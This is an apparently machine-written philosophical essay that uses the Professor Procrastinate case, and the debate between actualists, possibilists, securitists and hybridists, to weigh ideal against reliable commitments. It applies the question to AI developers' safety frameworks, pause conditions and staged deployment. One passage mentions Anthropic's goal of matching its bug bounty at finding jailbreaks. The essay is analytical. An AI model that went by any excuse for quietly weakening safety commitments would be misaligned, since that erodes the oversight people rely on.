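# Choosing a weaker commitment that will be kept over an ideal one that may not be

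## The choice between a better commitment and a more reliable one

People, companies and states often have to decide how much to promise. The most demanding promise may do the most good if kept, but it may also be the most likely to be broken, and a broken promise can leave people worse off than a modest one would have. Moral philosophers have argued about such choices since the 1970s, mostly through small invented cases about unreliable people. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem when they publish promises about how they will handle dangerous systems they have not built yet.

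The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which the philosopher Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, introduced in 1978. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives, a graduate student will soon present a paper as a job talk, the lecture a university hears before it decides whom to hire. The student asks Procrastinate to review the paper beforehand. She can say yes or no, and if she says yes she can later do the work or leave it undone. From best to worst, the outcomes are:

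1. She agrees and reviews the paper. The student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. She declines. The student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer.
3. She agrees and never reviews the paper. The student gets no offer at all.

If Procrastinate agrees to do the review, she will not do it. She has the time and the skill, and nothing will prevent her, but she will keep choosing to do something else. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, retells a 1986 variant by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which a friend wants the professor to review a new book, and stresses that the professor "suffers from a vice, not a compulsion." Baker's professor also knows this about himself. The question in both versions is whether the professor should say yes.

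The case is hard because Procrastinate has both an ideal option and a safe second-best one, and she will freely fail to do the review, as anyone who knows her can predict. Agreeing is the first step towards the best outcome, but her failure makes it a step towards the worst. If any of these conditions changed, the puzzle would mostly go away. If she were going to do the review, she should obviously agree. If she were due in hospital that week and could not do it, the best outcome would not be available and she should obviously decline. If a second reviewer were standing by anyway, agreeing and then not doing the review would do little harm, since the harm presumably arises because a student who has a yes from Procrastinate stops looking for anybody else.

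Timmerman and Cohen describe a similar case in *Actualism and possibilism*. Ellen has invited her friend Brandi to hear her play at a local bar. It would be best for Brandi to go and be supportive. But Ellen is a mediocre musician, and if Brandi went, she would get irritated and choose not to be supportive, which would deeply hurt Ellen. Staying home would therefore be better than what would actually happen if Brandi went. The problem can also arise with only one person, as in Christopher Woodard's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, of a nervous flyer who would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but who would buy the ticket and then not board.

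Philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do. The main camps are actualists, who count what she would do later, and possibilists, who count only what she could do. Their dispute does not depend on certainty about the future. Baker points out, about a parallel case, that the dilemma remains if the failure is only extremely probable. Usually, no one can know more than such a probability about a real promise.

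### What makes something a commitment

A *commitment* is an undertaking about one's own future conduct that others, or one's later self, may rely on, and that one loses something by breaking. The usual philosophical definition is narrower. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes a commitment as a relation between two people and an action. For example, Susie has to pick up the children from school because she has told Jennifer that she will, Jennifer has acknowledged it, and both of them know all this. This definition works well for a favour between friends but less well for a company that publishes a policy to the public, since no particular person accepts it. It also leaves out what people undertake towards themselves.

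The clause about cost answers an old objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release. A company that can amend its own policy at will is in much the same position, unless it loses something by amending it. The loss need not be a legal penalty. On September 29, 2026, executives of six large AI companies signed a two-page White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that ignored it would mainly damage its own reputation. That is a weak deterrent, but it is probably enough to make the accord a commitment.

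The *ideal commitment* is the one that would have the best results if its maker kept it in full. For Procrastinate, this is the promise to review the paper. A *robust commitment* requires less, and its maker is more likely to keep it under pressure. Procrastinate's refusal is the extreme case, since it requires nothing. A real professor with her habits could promise something in between, such as discussing the paper for an hour on a fixed afternoon.

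*Follow-through* means doing what the commitment requires when the time comes, and the letter *p* stands for its chance. In Procrastinate's story *p* is zero if she agrees, because the story says so. *Breach* is the failure to follow through, and it includes quietly rewriting the commitment once it starts to bind. If Procrastinate explained on the eve of the job talk that by "review" she had only ever meant a look at the abstract, she would have broken her word as surely as if she had said nothing. An *escape clause* is different, because it states in advance the condition under which she may relax the commitment without breaking it. ("I'll do it unless my own grant deadline moves" gives the student fair warning.)

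Forecasts, aspirations and bare intentions can all sound like commitments. Someone who forecasts "I'll probably be done by Friday" and then isn't has made a mistake about the future but has not necessarily wronged anyone. An aspiration is a goal that one means to work towards and may miss. A bare intention is a decision that one can drop without answering to another person. A commitment does not require an intention. *Making Sense of Self Talk*, a paper on communication, treats commitments as obligations rather than states of mind, so an insincere commitment is as binding as a sincere one. Procrastinate is therefore bound by her yes even if she never meant it.

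Corporate documents tend to mix commitments, forecasts and goals, sometimes within a paragraph. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, distinguishes them fairly carefully. The company commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It forecasts that it will keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, but says it cannot guarantee this. It describes the goals in a companion document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public but "not hard commitments".

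One of those aspirational goals was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its restrictions) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) give the target date, January 1, 2027, and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic finished early, in October 2026. If it had missed the date, it would have had to give itself an honest bad grade in public, but it would not have been in breach, as it would have been if the goal were a commitment.

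The distinction matters because other people plan around commitments. In the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a promise is an invitation to rely on the promiser, and relying means both expecting the promised act and arranging one's own affairs around it. That usually involves giving something up. Michael and colleagues adapt an example about two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who smoke together every afternoon. They always use Polly's lighter, so Pam stops bringing her own. One day Polly doesn't turn up, and Pam is worse off than if she had never relied on her. The student who stops looking for another reviewer has likewise given up her alternative.

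A commitment is also valuable mostly because people rely on it. If nobody believes that Procrastinate will do the review, her promise doesn't help anyone plan, but breaking it also does less harm because the student will have asked somebody else as well. The danger is greater when people still believe a promiser who is going to fail.

### Two opposite errors

A person can go wrong by making a promise they will not keep, or by settling for a weaker one than they could have kept. Most everyday advice about promises guards against only one of these mistakes.

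In *The Promising Puzzle*, Brinkerhoff describes a problem with the rule that people should promise only what they rationally believe they will do. The rule seems plausible, but applied strictly it would forbid some of the most important promises people make, such as promises to stay faithful or give up smoking. Many people who set out to do these things fail, so anyone who goes by the evidence should admit a significant chance of failing too.

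One response is to promise less. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) maintain that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically withdraw the promise to act and promise to try instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks this doesn't work. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he asks the reader to imagine telling the person one loves, "I promise to try to be faithful to you", and observes that the promise rings hollow. A promise to try is honest about the odds, and for a hard task with an uncertain outcome it may be all that anyone can responsibly offer. But almost any effort will count as trying, so the promise is difficult to break and gives the other person little to plan around.

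The two errors also differ in how visible they are. If Procrastinate promises the review and doesn't write it, the student is left without a job and people can see that she is to blame. If she would have written it but declines because she is too pessimistic about her own character, the student takes a second-rate job and nobody learns that a first-rate one was within reach. Overpromising will therefore look like the more common error whether or not it is, and a person who wants to promise little will always have examples of broken promises to cite.

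Companies can make commitments that are too hard to keep or too weak to serve their purpose. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it judged some of the higher requirements very hard to meet alone, but said that defining them to make compliance easy would have undermined the policy's spirit (Anthropic, 2026).

### Commitments that AI developers make

An AI developer is in a position rather like Procrastinate's. It can easily agree now to do something burdensome later, when it may be under pressure from rivals and behind schedule. Four terms come up often in discussions of such promises.

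A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the framework might call for filters that block such requests and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version no longer in force, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require the leading developers to publish frameworks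 of some kind.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have stated protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay if they are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may release such a model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model until it can. If-then commitments are attractive partly because people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same text, since the sceptics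 expect it to require little of them beyond some testing. But the condition also makes follow-through hard to judge in advance, because until a model nears the tripwire, a developer that means to keep the promise will look much like one that does not.

*Staged deployment* means releasing a model to successively wider groups and deciding before each step whether to continue. A developer might begin with its own staff, then move to a few hundred outside testers, selected customers, and finally the public. It can stop or go back at any point. The developer only has to promise to look at what happened with each group before moving to the next, rather than promise at the outset that the model will be safe for everyone.

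A *pause condition* is a stated circumstance in which a developer will stop training, using or releasing models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first RSP contained one, which committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A company can also pause without having promised to. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards across the industry.

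Anthropic's latest step combines actions with a loose pause condition. At the end of November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to review the delay in January and extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress, as Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports. The condition is loose because Anthropic itself will decide whether it is satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent measures voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. A *unilateral* commitment holds whatever others do, while a *conditional*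 one holds only if others do likewise.

Anyone choosing between an ideal commitment and a more reliable one, whether a professor or a company, has to settle several questions in order. The first is whether one's own predicted failure may count as a reason at all. If it may, one has to separate what one cannot do from what one merely will not do, and then estimate *p* from the record, including the record of others who have made similar promises. It makes sense only after that to compare how much each commitment is worth if kept and how much harm it does if broken. If the weaker one comes out ahead, it still needs designing, because modest promises get broken too. AI developers then have to apply the result to the text of a safety framework, the stages of a release and the conditions for a pause. The last step is to ask whether a particular weakening was justified or was only an excuse.

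## Decide whether your own predicted failure counts

Suppose Procrastinate knows herself well enough to predict that she will agree to review the student's paper and then not do it. She could treat this prediction as a reason to decline, or she could disregard it because the failure would be entirely her own doing and she could avoid it.

Philosophers usually simplify the question by assuming that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do if she agreed to review the paper, that she could nevertheless do otherwise, and that she knows everything relevant. Actualists and possibilists both accept that she is able to agree and then review the paper, and disagree only about whether to count that course among her options when deciding what she ought to do. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, note that actualists need only hold that what someone would freely do can make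 a difference to her obligations, not that it always does. The debate began among utilitarians, but anyone who thinks people have some reason to bring about good results has to take a side.

### Possibilism and actualism

*Possibilism* is the view that a person ought to do something if and only if it is part of the best course of action she could follow for the rest of her life. Its best-known defenders are Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman. In Feldman's formulation, a person ought to bring about whatever happens in all the best possible worlds still open to her.

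To apply possibilism to Procrastinate, one lists the courses she can follow (agree and review, decline, agree and not review) and picks the best, which is agreeing and reviewing. She cannot do that without agreeing, so she ought to agree, whatever her habits are. "Can" is used in a weak sense here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can follow a course if she is able to take the first step, would be able to take the second once she had taken the first, and so on to the end.

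*Actualism*, in its simplest form, is the view that a person ought to do something if and only if she can do it and doing it would in fact turn out better than anything else she could do at that moment. Holly Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently worked out the first versions in 1976. Procrastinate can now either agree or decline. Agreeing would in fact leave the student with no offer, and declining would get the student a second-rate one, so on this view Procrastinate ought to decline.

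The simple definition also applies to whole plans, which has an awkward consequence. If Procrastinate were to agree and review the paper, the student would get a first-rate offer, which is better than any other outcome. So she ought to agree and review. But she also ought to decline, and she cannot do both.

Goldman avoided the clash by taking the steps in order. Under her 1976 theory, Procrastinate ought to choose, from the acts she can perform immediately, the one that would lead to the best sequel, and then do the same at the next step. Agreeing is ruled out at the first step, so the question of reviewing the paper never arises. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter instead kept both verdicts. In their view, which the Encyclopedia calls contextualist actualism, what a person ought to do depends on which set of options is being considered. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are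 just agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and review if they include every plan she could carry through over the coming weeks.

This means giving up an inference that most people make without noticing. If you ought to do A and B, then surely you ought to do A:

O(A and B) → O(A) and O(B)

Jackson and Pargetter reject it because they judge each option by what would happen if the person took it, and a plan can have a good result even when taking its first step would have a bad one. In the Encyclopedia's example, drinking a Coke would give you five units of pleasure and drinking a Pepsi would take away ten, but if you drank a soda, you would drink a Pepsi. Drinking a Coke is the best thing you can do, and it requires drinking a soda, yet drinking a soda would turn out badly. In the same way, agreeing and reviewing would have an excellent result, but agreeing would not, because Procrastinate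 would not go on to review.

Jackson and Pargetter answer the worry that it is unfair to give someone two obligations she cannot meet together. If Procrastinate agreed and wrote the review, it would be false that she would fail after agreeing, so she would never have had an obligation to decline. She therefore has a way of doing nothing wrong. But this doesn't help her much in replying to the student's email, since it leaves open which of the two verdicts she should act on.

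### The case against ignoring the prediction

The main objection to possibilism is that it can require someone to take the first step towards a disaster. Zimmerman's example is an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to accept and behave well, but a guest who accepted would in fact get drunk and ruin the day. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman add that the guest, Alice, would then drive home and kill three pedestrians. Nothing she could decide beforehand would stop her from drinking at the wedding. A possibilist must still hold that she ought to accept, however many people she would kill.

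A related objection concerns advice. If Procrastinate asks a friend who knows what will happen whether to take on the review, the friend should tell her to decline. This suggests that she ought to decline. Feldman accepts the premise but denies the conclusion. He points out that advisers also have to do the best they can, and that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. This is plausible for the child but harder to accept for Procrastinate, who is asking because she wants to act on the answer. It is harder still if she must advise herself, because she can't very well mislead herself for her own good.

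Christopher Woodard challenges possibilism with the case of a nervous flyer who would buy a plane ticket and then not board. No one else's interests are at stake, and it seems obvious that she should save her money. If her future refusal to board affects what is prudent, Woodard asks, why should a future refusal not affect what is moral? Zimmerman replies that possibilists can treat the two alike, since both depend on what the person controls. The flyer controls whether she boards, so she ought to buy the ticket and get on the plane. This is consistent, but it implies that she ought to buy a ticket she is going to waste. The Encyclopedia notes that intuitions about such prudential cases are mixed.

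The best possibilist defence distinguishes two sorts of obligation, as Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman both do. An *unconditional obligation* is simply what a person ought to do. A *conditional obligation* is what she ought to do given that something else is the case. Procrastinate unconditionally ought to agree, because she ought to agree and review. Given that she would not review, however, she ought to decline. Similarly, Alice ought to go to the wedding and stay sober, but given that she won't stay sober, she ought to stay at home.

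This makes the objections much weaker, but it also concedes a good deal. Someone deciding what to promise mostly wants to know what to do given what she will later do, and on that question the possibilist now agrees with the actualist. The possibilist still insists that Procrastinate has no right to treat the condition as bad luck, since it holds only because she is going to make it hold.

### The case against relying on it

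Critics object that actualism excuses people too easily. It implies that Procrastinate is allowed to say no to the student only because she is unreliable, since a conscientious colleague with the same skills and the same free afternoon would have to say yes. If actualism is right, a person can escape an obligation by having a bad enough character, or even by intending to do the job badly.

The complaint becomes more serious when the safe option is terrible. In one hypothetical case, a murderer could avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. One death is better than ten, so a simple actualist has to conclude that he ought to kill someone today. Almost everyone finds this unacceptable, because he could stop killing people.

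Contextualists reply that the murderer has more than one obligation. Killing one person is the best thing he can do today, but killing nobody is the best he can do over the two days, so if he kills today he violates his obligation to kill nobody. Goldman's and Sobel's early theories don't imply even this violation, because they give him a single obligation, which he meets by killing one person.

Whether the reply is enough depends on which obligation he should act on. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) describe Tammy, who has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will later catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she won't do it again. Contextualists say that Tammy should torture the cat for five minutes when the alternative is what she would otherwise do, but that when all her options are considered,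 she should not torture it at all. Jackson (2014) maintained that she should be guided by the first obligation, because she cannot now ensure that she fulfills the second. Timmerman and Swenson object that she would then be following moral guidance that guarantees she does wrong. They also imagine that Tammy finds the five minutes horrifying and would have enjoyed the ten. She has then made a real sacrifice to reduce the cat's suffering, and the simple actualist seems to have to praise her for it.

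Comparing an option only with what the person would do otherwise creates a further problem. Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* describes Alice (not the wedding guest), who is about to serve her love rival Betty a glass of arsenic solution. She could instead serve water, bleach, ammonia or Drano, a drain cleaner that would permanently damage Betty's throat but not kill her. If Alice didn't serve the Drano, she would serve the arsenic, so on a yes-or-no comparison she ought to serve the Drano. That is absurd, because she could serve water. A contextualist can answer that Alice should compare all five glasses, but nothing in the theory requires her to. Almost any weak promise looks good compared with the worst thing its maker might do instead, so it has to be compared with the other promises its maker would keep.

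### What securitism changes

*Securitism* is meant to keep what is plausible in actualism while closing some of the loopholes. Its defenders take some of a person's failures as given, but not others. A course of action is *securable* for a person at a given time if she could then form an intention that would result in her carrying out the whole course. She ought to do an act if and only if it belongs to the best course she can now secure. (If several courses tie for best, she ought to do whatever they all include.) Goldman moved to a view of this kind in 1978, and Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross have since developed their own versions.

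Procrastinate's obligation now depends on why she would fail. In a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Portmore, she would accept the request only to hurt the student with a false promise. It is still true that if she accepted, she would not do the review. But she could sincerely decide to accept and write comments, and if she did, she would write them. Agreeing and reviewing is therefore securable, and it is also the best course, so she ought to agree. Her malice does not excuse her from agreeing, although it would under Goldman's 1976 theory.

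In the other variant, however firmly she resolves today to write the review, she will choose to do something else when the time comes. She ought to decline because that is the best course she can secure now, even though she will be able to write the review next week.

Portmore explains why he draws the line here with another case. Dr. Singh has two drugs, A and B, for her patient Patrick, who has a painful but not fatal condition. Both drugs together would cure him, either one alone would kill him, and giving him neither would leave him incurable. Singh is Patrick's jilted lover, and she is about to kill him by injecting only A. If we take it as given that she won't inject B, then she should not inject A. But it would be strange to take that as given when she has one syringe in each hand and controls both equally. Portmore concludes that when we judge whether someone ought to do one thing,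 we should not treat another thing she will do as settled if she now has the same control over both. But securitists treat a choice that she will make next week no matter what she intends today much as they would treat another person's choice.

Portmore adds that a way of securing a course of action doesn't count if it depends on an irrational belief. If, at two in the afternoon, Doug could secure a healthy dinner at six only by coming to believe, irrationally, that his life depended on it, then at two he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner. The intention that secures a course of action need not cover every detail. Someone starting a PhD can't intend to write up an idea she hasn't had yet, but a general intention to do what the degree requires may be enough to get her through.

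For most promises this seems roughly the right test. It is stricter than simple actualism, since "I know what I'm like" no longer excuses a refusal, and it doesn't lead anyone into a disaster that she has no present means of preventing. But it still has loopholes. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, describe Gabi, who has exactly $500 and plans to buy a PlayStation tomorrow. If she still has the money tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it just by deciding to. She won't, and nothing she intends today would change that. Knowing this, and wishing to avoid doing anything wrong, she buys the PlayStation today. Securitists have to say that buying it tomorrow would be wrong but buying it today is fine, even though the three people die either way and for the same reason.

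Another difficulty is that securitists may have to reverse their verdicts later. In Ross's example, Satanists are about to kidnap and corrupt a woman named Sally. Whatever she intends now, she will kill her child in five years, although she will be able to refrain when the day comes. The best course she can secure now includes killing the child in the less painful of two ways. Securitism therefore implies that she is now obligated to do that in five years, but that when the time comes she will be obligated not to kill the child at all. Ross designed his own version of securitism to avoid this result, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that it doesn't succeed. With ordinary promises too, a person may have to plan around her own future failure, but this does not make the failure any more acceptable when it happens.

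### Owing one thing and doing another

Both sides seem partly right. Procrastinate should probably not agree to the review, but she also shouldn't be satisfied with herself for declining. Several philosophers have tried to accept both claims by arguing that more than one "ought" applies to her.

Goldman distinguished a *primary obligation* from a *secondary obligation*, which applies to someone who is not going to meet the primary one. It is better to meet the secondary obligation than to violate both. In 1979, Michael McKinsey went further and allowed any number of levels. The Encyclopedia illustrates his view with Ben, who has three buttons. The first kills one person, the second two and the third three. He ought to press none of them. If he is going to press one anyway, he ought to press the first, and if he won't press that one, the second. If he presses none, he has only one obligation,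 which he meets. If he presses the second, he violates two obligations, and if he presses the third, he violates three.

McKinsey's scheme suits graded promises well. Suppose Procrastinate could promise an hour's discussion instead of a full review, she would turn up for it, and it would help the student more than a refusal. Her best course is still to agree to the full review and write it. Her second best is to offer the hour and keep the appointment, her third is to decline, and her worst is to agree to the review and then do nothing. If she is not going to write the review, she ought to offer the hour, but offering it doesn't cancel her original obligation to agree to the review and write it. If a colleague asked why she had not offered more, she could truthfully say "because I wouldn't have done it", but that would admit her failing without justifying it.

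Goldman's own scheme is less demanding than McKinsey's in one respect. Her primary obligations follow her later, securitist theory, so Procrastinate remains obliged to write the full review only if some present intention would lead Procrastinate to write it. In McKinsey's scheme, Procrastinate remains obliged as long as Procrastinate is able to write it, in the weak sense of "able" that possibilists use.

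Timmerman and Cohen defend what they call hybridism. In the version Timmerman favours, a person has one kind of moral obligation, the possibilist obligation to follow the best course she can. A separate practical "ought" concerns how she should act. If meeting the obligation is under her present control, she should meet it. Otherwise she should normally choose the least bad of the things she can now make sure of doing.

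Timmerman and Cohen test this on a nastier professor, Smith. If she agrees to review the paper, she will plagiarise it and murder the student to avoid being caught. If she declines, she will still plagiarise it, but will only talk the student into leaving philosophy. She could also agree, review the paper and do none of these things, in which case the student would publish it in a leading journal, but nothing she intends now would bring that about. Smith has an obligation to agree and review the paper, but in practice she should decline. If she does, people can still blame her for failing to meet her obligation, so her character does not excuse her, and nobody has advised her to take the step that leads to murder.

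Their alternative version gives Smith two obligations, one based on the character she has and the other on the character she would have had if she had always done what she should. The two versions give different results in the odd case where Smith has just come into existence, fully grown and already wicked. Under the alternative version, her only obligation is to decline, because she has no past failings. Under Timmerman's preferred version, she is still obligated to write the review.

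In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman puts the hybrid view to more practical use. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the resources they give. The philosopher Peter Singer advises them to reconsider sacrifices that make them bitter, and William MacAskill warns them against careers in which they would burn out. Both take predicted failure into account, as actualists do. But effective altruists also criticise people who give to a charity close to their heart when another would do more good, which ignores the possibility that the donor would soon stop giving to the better one. Timmerman thinks that someone likely to lose interest often should, in practice, support the less effective charity, though she would still fall short of what she owes. In *Sweatshops and Free Action*, Timmerman and Zakhem (2020) find similar unstated assumptions in well-known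 arguments about business ethics.

The obvious objection to hybridism is that it implies people should sometimes do wrong. On this view, Procrastinate should decline, even though declining is wrong. That is uncomfortable, but it seems accurate for someone who could do better and isn't going to. It also gives her a reason to try to change, which she would lack if declining left her nothing to regret.

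### The duty to become more reliable

So far, we have treated Procrastinate's unreliability as fixed. Often a person can do something about their unreliability, and in those cases possibilism is the view that looks too lenient.

Apathetic Andy has some spare money that he ought to give to charity tomorrow. If he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, which he finds tedious, he will give it. If he spends tonight playing video games, he will keep the money and buy more games, though he could still give it away. In this example, gaming tonight and giving tomorrow would be just as good as reading tonight and giving tomorrow, and nothing he could do would be better. Possibilists therefore have to say that Andy may play, because playing is part of one of the best courses he could follow, even though he won't follow it. Actualists conclude that he ought to read, because he will give the money only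 if he does.

Timmerman and Swenson make the case harder for possibilists. Their version of Andy, Lazy Larry, could save three lives with $500, and his gaming would give his opponents a tiny bit of pleasure. The best course he could follow now includes the games, so a possibilist has to say that he ought to play them. Possibilists can't always answer by blaming Larry for keeping the money tomorrow, because he may be wrong about himself and find the willpower to donate after all. He would still seem blameworthy for having spent the evening on games when he believed that three lives depended on his reading.

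The same reasoning applies to Procrastinate. Suppose she would write the review if she first arranged to work on it alongside a colleague on Thursday. She can then secure today the whole course of arranging the session, agreeing to write the review and writing it, so by actualist and securitist standards she ought to take that course. Her predicted failure doesn't justify declining, because the prediction holds only if she goes without help that she could easily get. She therefore ought to look for such help before falling back on a weaker promise.

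Timmerman and Swenson suggest that actualists can blame people for playing safe if those people are responsible for needing to. If Gabi is selfish because of years of selfish choices, she may be to blame for buying the PlayStation today, even if she is now permitted to buy it. It is much less clear that she is to blame if she never had a chance to become a better person. By the same standard, someone who makes the same modest promise every year, citing the same weakness and doing nothing about it, becomes more blameworthy over time, even if the promise is right each year.

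### Where the views agree

The Encyclopedia reported no consensus in 2019 on which of these views is correct, and later work has added positions without settling the matter. *Probabilism* (Cohen and Timmerman 2023) questions an assumption that nearly everyone in the debate had shared, that there is a fact about what a person would freely do. It argues that if a free choice requires an open future, there is no such fact yet, only a probability between 0 and 1.

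They illustrate the difference with a doctor, Stella, whose patient needs two injections. Both together will cure him, but the first alone will harm him. Suppose Stella would give the first injection and then choose not to give the second. If a single injection would kill him, and being cured is only slightly better than staying ill, most people will think she shouldn't start. If he will die tomorrow anyway unless she cures him today, most people will think she should. Actualists must tell her not to start in either case, and possibilists must tell her to start in both, so neither group can accept both judgments. Cohen and Timmerman think both judgments make sense once we weigh the chance that she will finish together with what is at stake.

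The older views agree about more than you might expect from their defenders' arguments. The table gives their verdicts on Procrastinate. In both columns, she would not write the review if she agreed to do it.

| View | A sincere resolution now would get the review written | No resolution now would get it written |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Agree | Agree; but given that she won't do the review, decline |
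| Actualism (Goldman's 1976 theory) | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Agree | Decline |
| Hybridism (Timmerman's preferred version) | Agree | Decline in practice, though she still owes the review |

Goldman's 1976 theory is the only one that permits Procrastinate to decline when a sincere resolution would be enough to make her follow through, and Goldman had given it up by 1978. When no resolution would be enough, only possibilists hold that she ought to agree, and even they can think that a friend should advise her to decline. Philosophers nearly all advise someone in that position to promise less, but they still disagree about whether she does wrong by declining and how much anyone may blame her.

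A predicted failure can be a reason to promise less, but all of these views also agree that it is never a reason to break a promise already made. If Procrastinate has said yes, wisely or not, and the paper is on her desk, she must review it. Cohen and Timmerman point out that no party to the debate thinks Alice, once she is at the wedding, may drink because she was always going to.

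## Separate what you cannot do from what you will not do

It matters who predicts a failure. A colleague who warns the student that Procrastinate won't write the review is passing on useful information, but if Procrastinate gives the same warning, the student can reasonably ask why Procrastinate won't write it.

### The kidnapper's argument

G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, a set of lectures in political philosophy, explains the difference with a kidnapping. (This is not the Cohen who writes with Timmerman.) A friend might reason with the parents of a kidnapped child as follows:

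1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will return this child only if the parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

This is sound advice, leaving aside complications such as the risk of encouraging other kidnappers. If the kidnapper phones and makes the same argument, changing only the pronouns, his premises are just as true, and the parents should probably still pay. But he hasn't justified taking their money, because the second premise is true only by his own choice, and he could make it false by letting the child go.

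Cohen notes that the kidnapper may even do the parents a service by telling them his terms, since otherwise they might not know how to get the child back. The kidnapper's main wrong is making the premise true, rather than reporting it. In the same way, Procrastinate does the student a favour by admitting that she wouldn't write the review, but the admission doesn't justify her.

Cohen's lectures were about tax. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent, and defenders of the cut argued that talented people would work less at the higher rate, which would leave the poor worse off. Cohen grants this for the sake of argument and imagines a highly paid manager explaining it to a poor person. The poor person can ask why the manager would work less when he would still be much richer. The manager can't reply that the poor need him to have the extra money,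 because he and people like him make it necessary.

Cohen turns this into a general test, the *interpersonal test*, for arguments that support a policy with a premise about how some people will behave. An argument passes if it could still justify the policy "when uttered by any member of society to any other member." If it could not, because of who is speaking or who is listening, it fails to provide a *comprehensive justification*, which requires that the predicted behaviour is itself justified. An argument typically fails when the speaker has to answer a question that nobody would ask a bystander, and has no good answer. The policy may still be the right one, as paying the ransom may be.

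People can avoid the awkward question by talking about themselves as if they were somebody else. Cohen observed that British academics who wanted higher pay tended to argue "academics will go abroad" rather than "we'll go abroad". A chief executive who says "the market won't tolerate a delay" may be doing the same thing if he sets the release date himself.

The main reply to Cohen came from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. The rich might answer that working so hard for less money wouldn't be worth their while, and that only an extreme moralist would deny people some right to pursue their own interests, even when this leaves others worse off. Cohen accepts this right but thinks it too modest to justify the gap between luxury and want in Britain at the time. He also exempts people with a special burden, such as overworked surgeons who would lead miserable lives without the extra pay. He gives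 less weight to the claim that the poor would do the same if they were rich, remarking that a slave needn't be impressed to hear that he too would have kept slaves if born a master.

Scheffler's reply is stronger for promises than for tax, because nobody owes a stranger unlimited effort. Procrastinate can tell the student without embarrassment that she wouldn't finish the review because it would mean losing a month's sleep, but not that she would watch television instead. She can pass the test without accepting the most demanding commitment if she has a reason for not keeping it that she could give to the person who would be worse off.

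The line between "can't" and "won't" is not always clear. Scheffler also pointed out that people can't summon every motive at will. A runner, for example, may need competition to reach his fastest times. Cohen conceded that he hadn't ruled out something similar for well-paid work. But he refused to count an inability that came only from being used to high pay or feeling entitled to it, because that would justify inequality by people's habit of it. Similarly, a company that "can't" slow down only because its managers are used to moving fast would be using that habit to justify its pace.

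### Predicting yourself while you decide

Jennie Louise (2009), in *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, separates two questions. The first is whether a person's predicted wrongdoing changes what she objectively ought to do, which is roughly what actualists and possibilists argue about. The second is whether she may use that prediction when deciding what to do. Louise answers yes to both, but to the second only under certain conditions.

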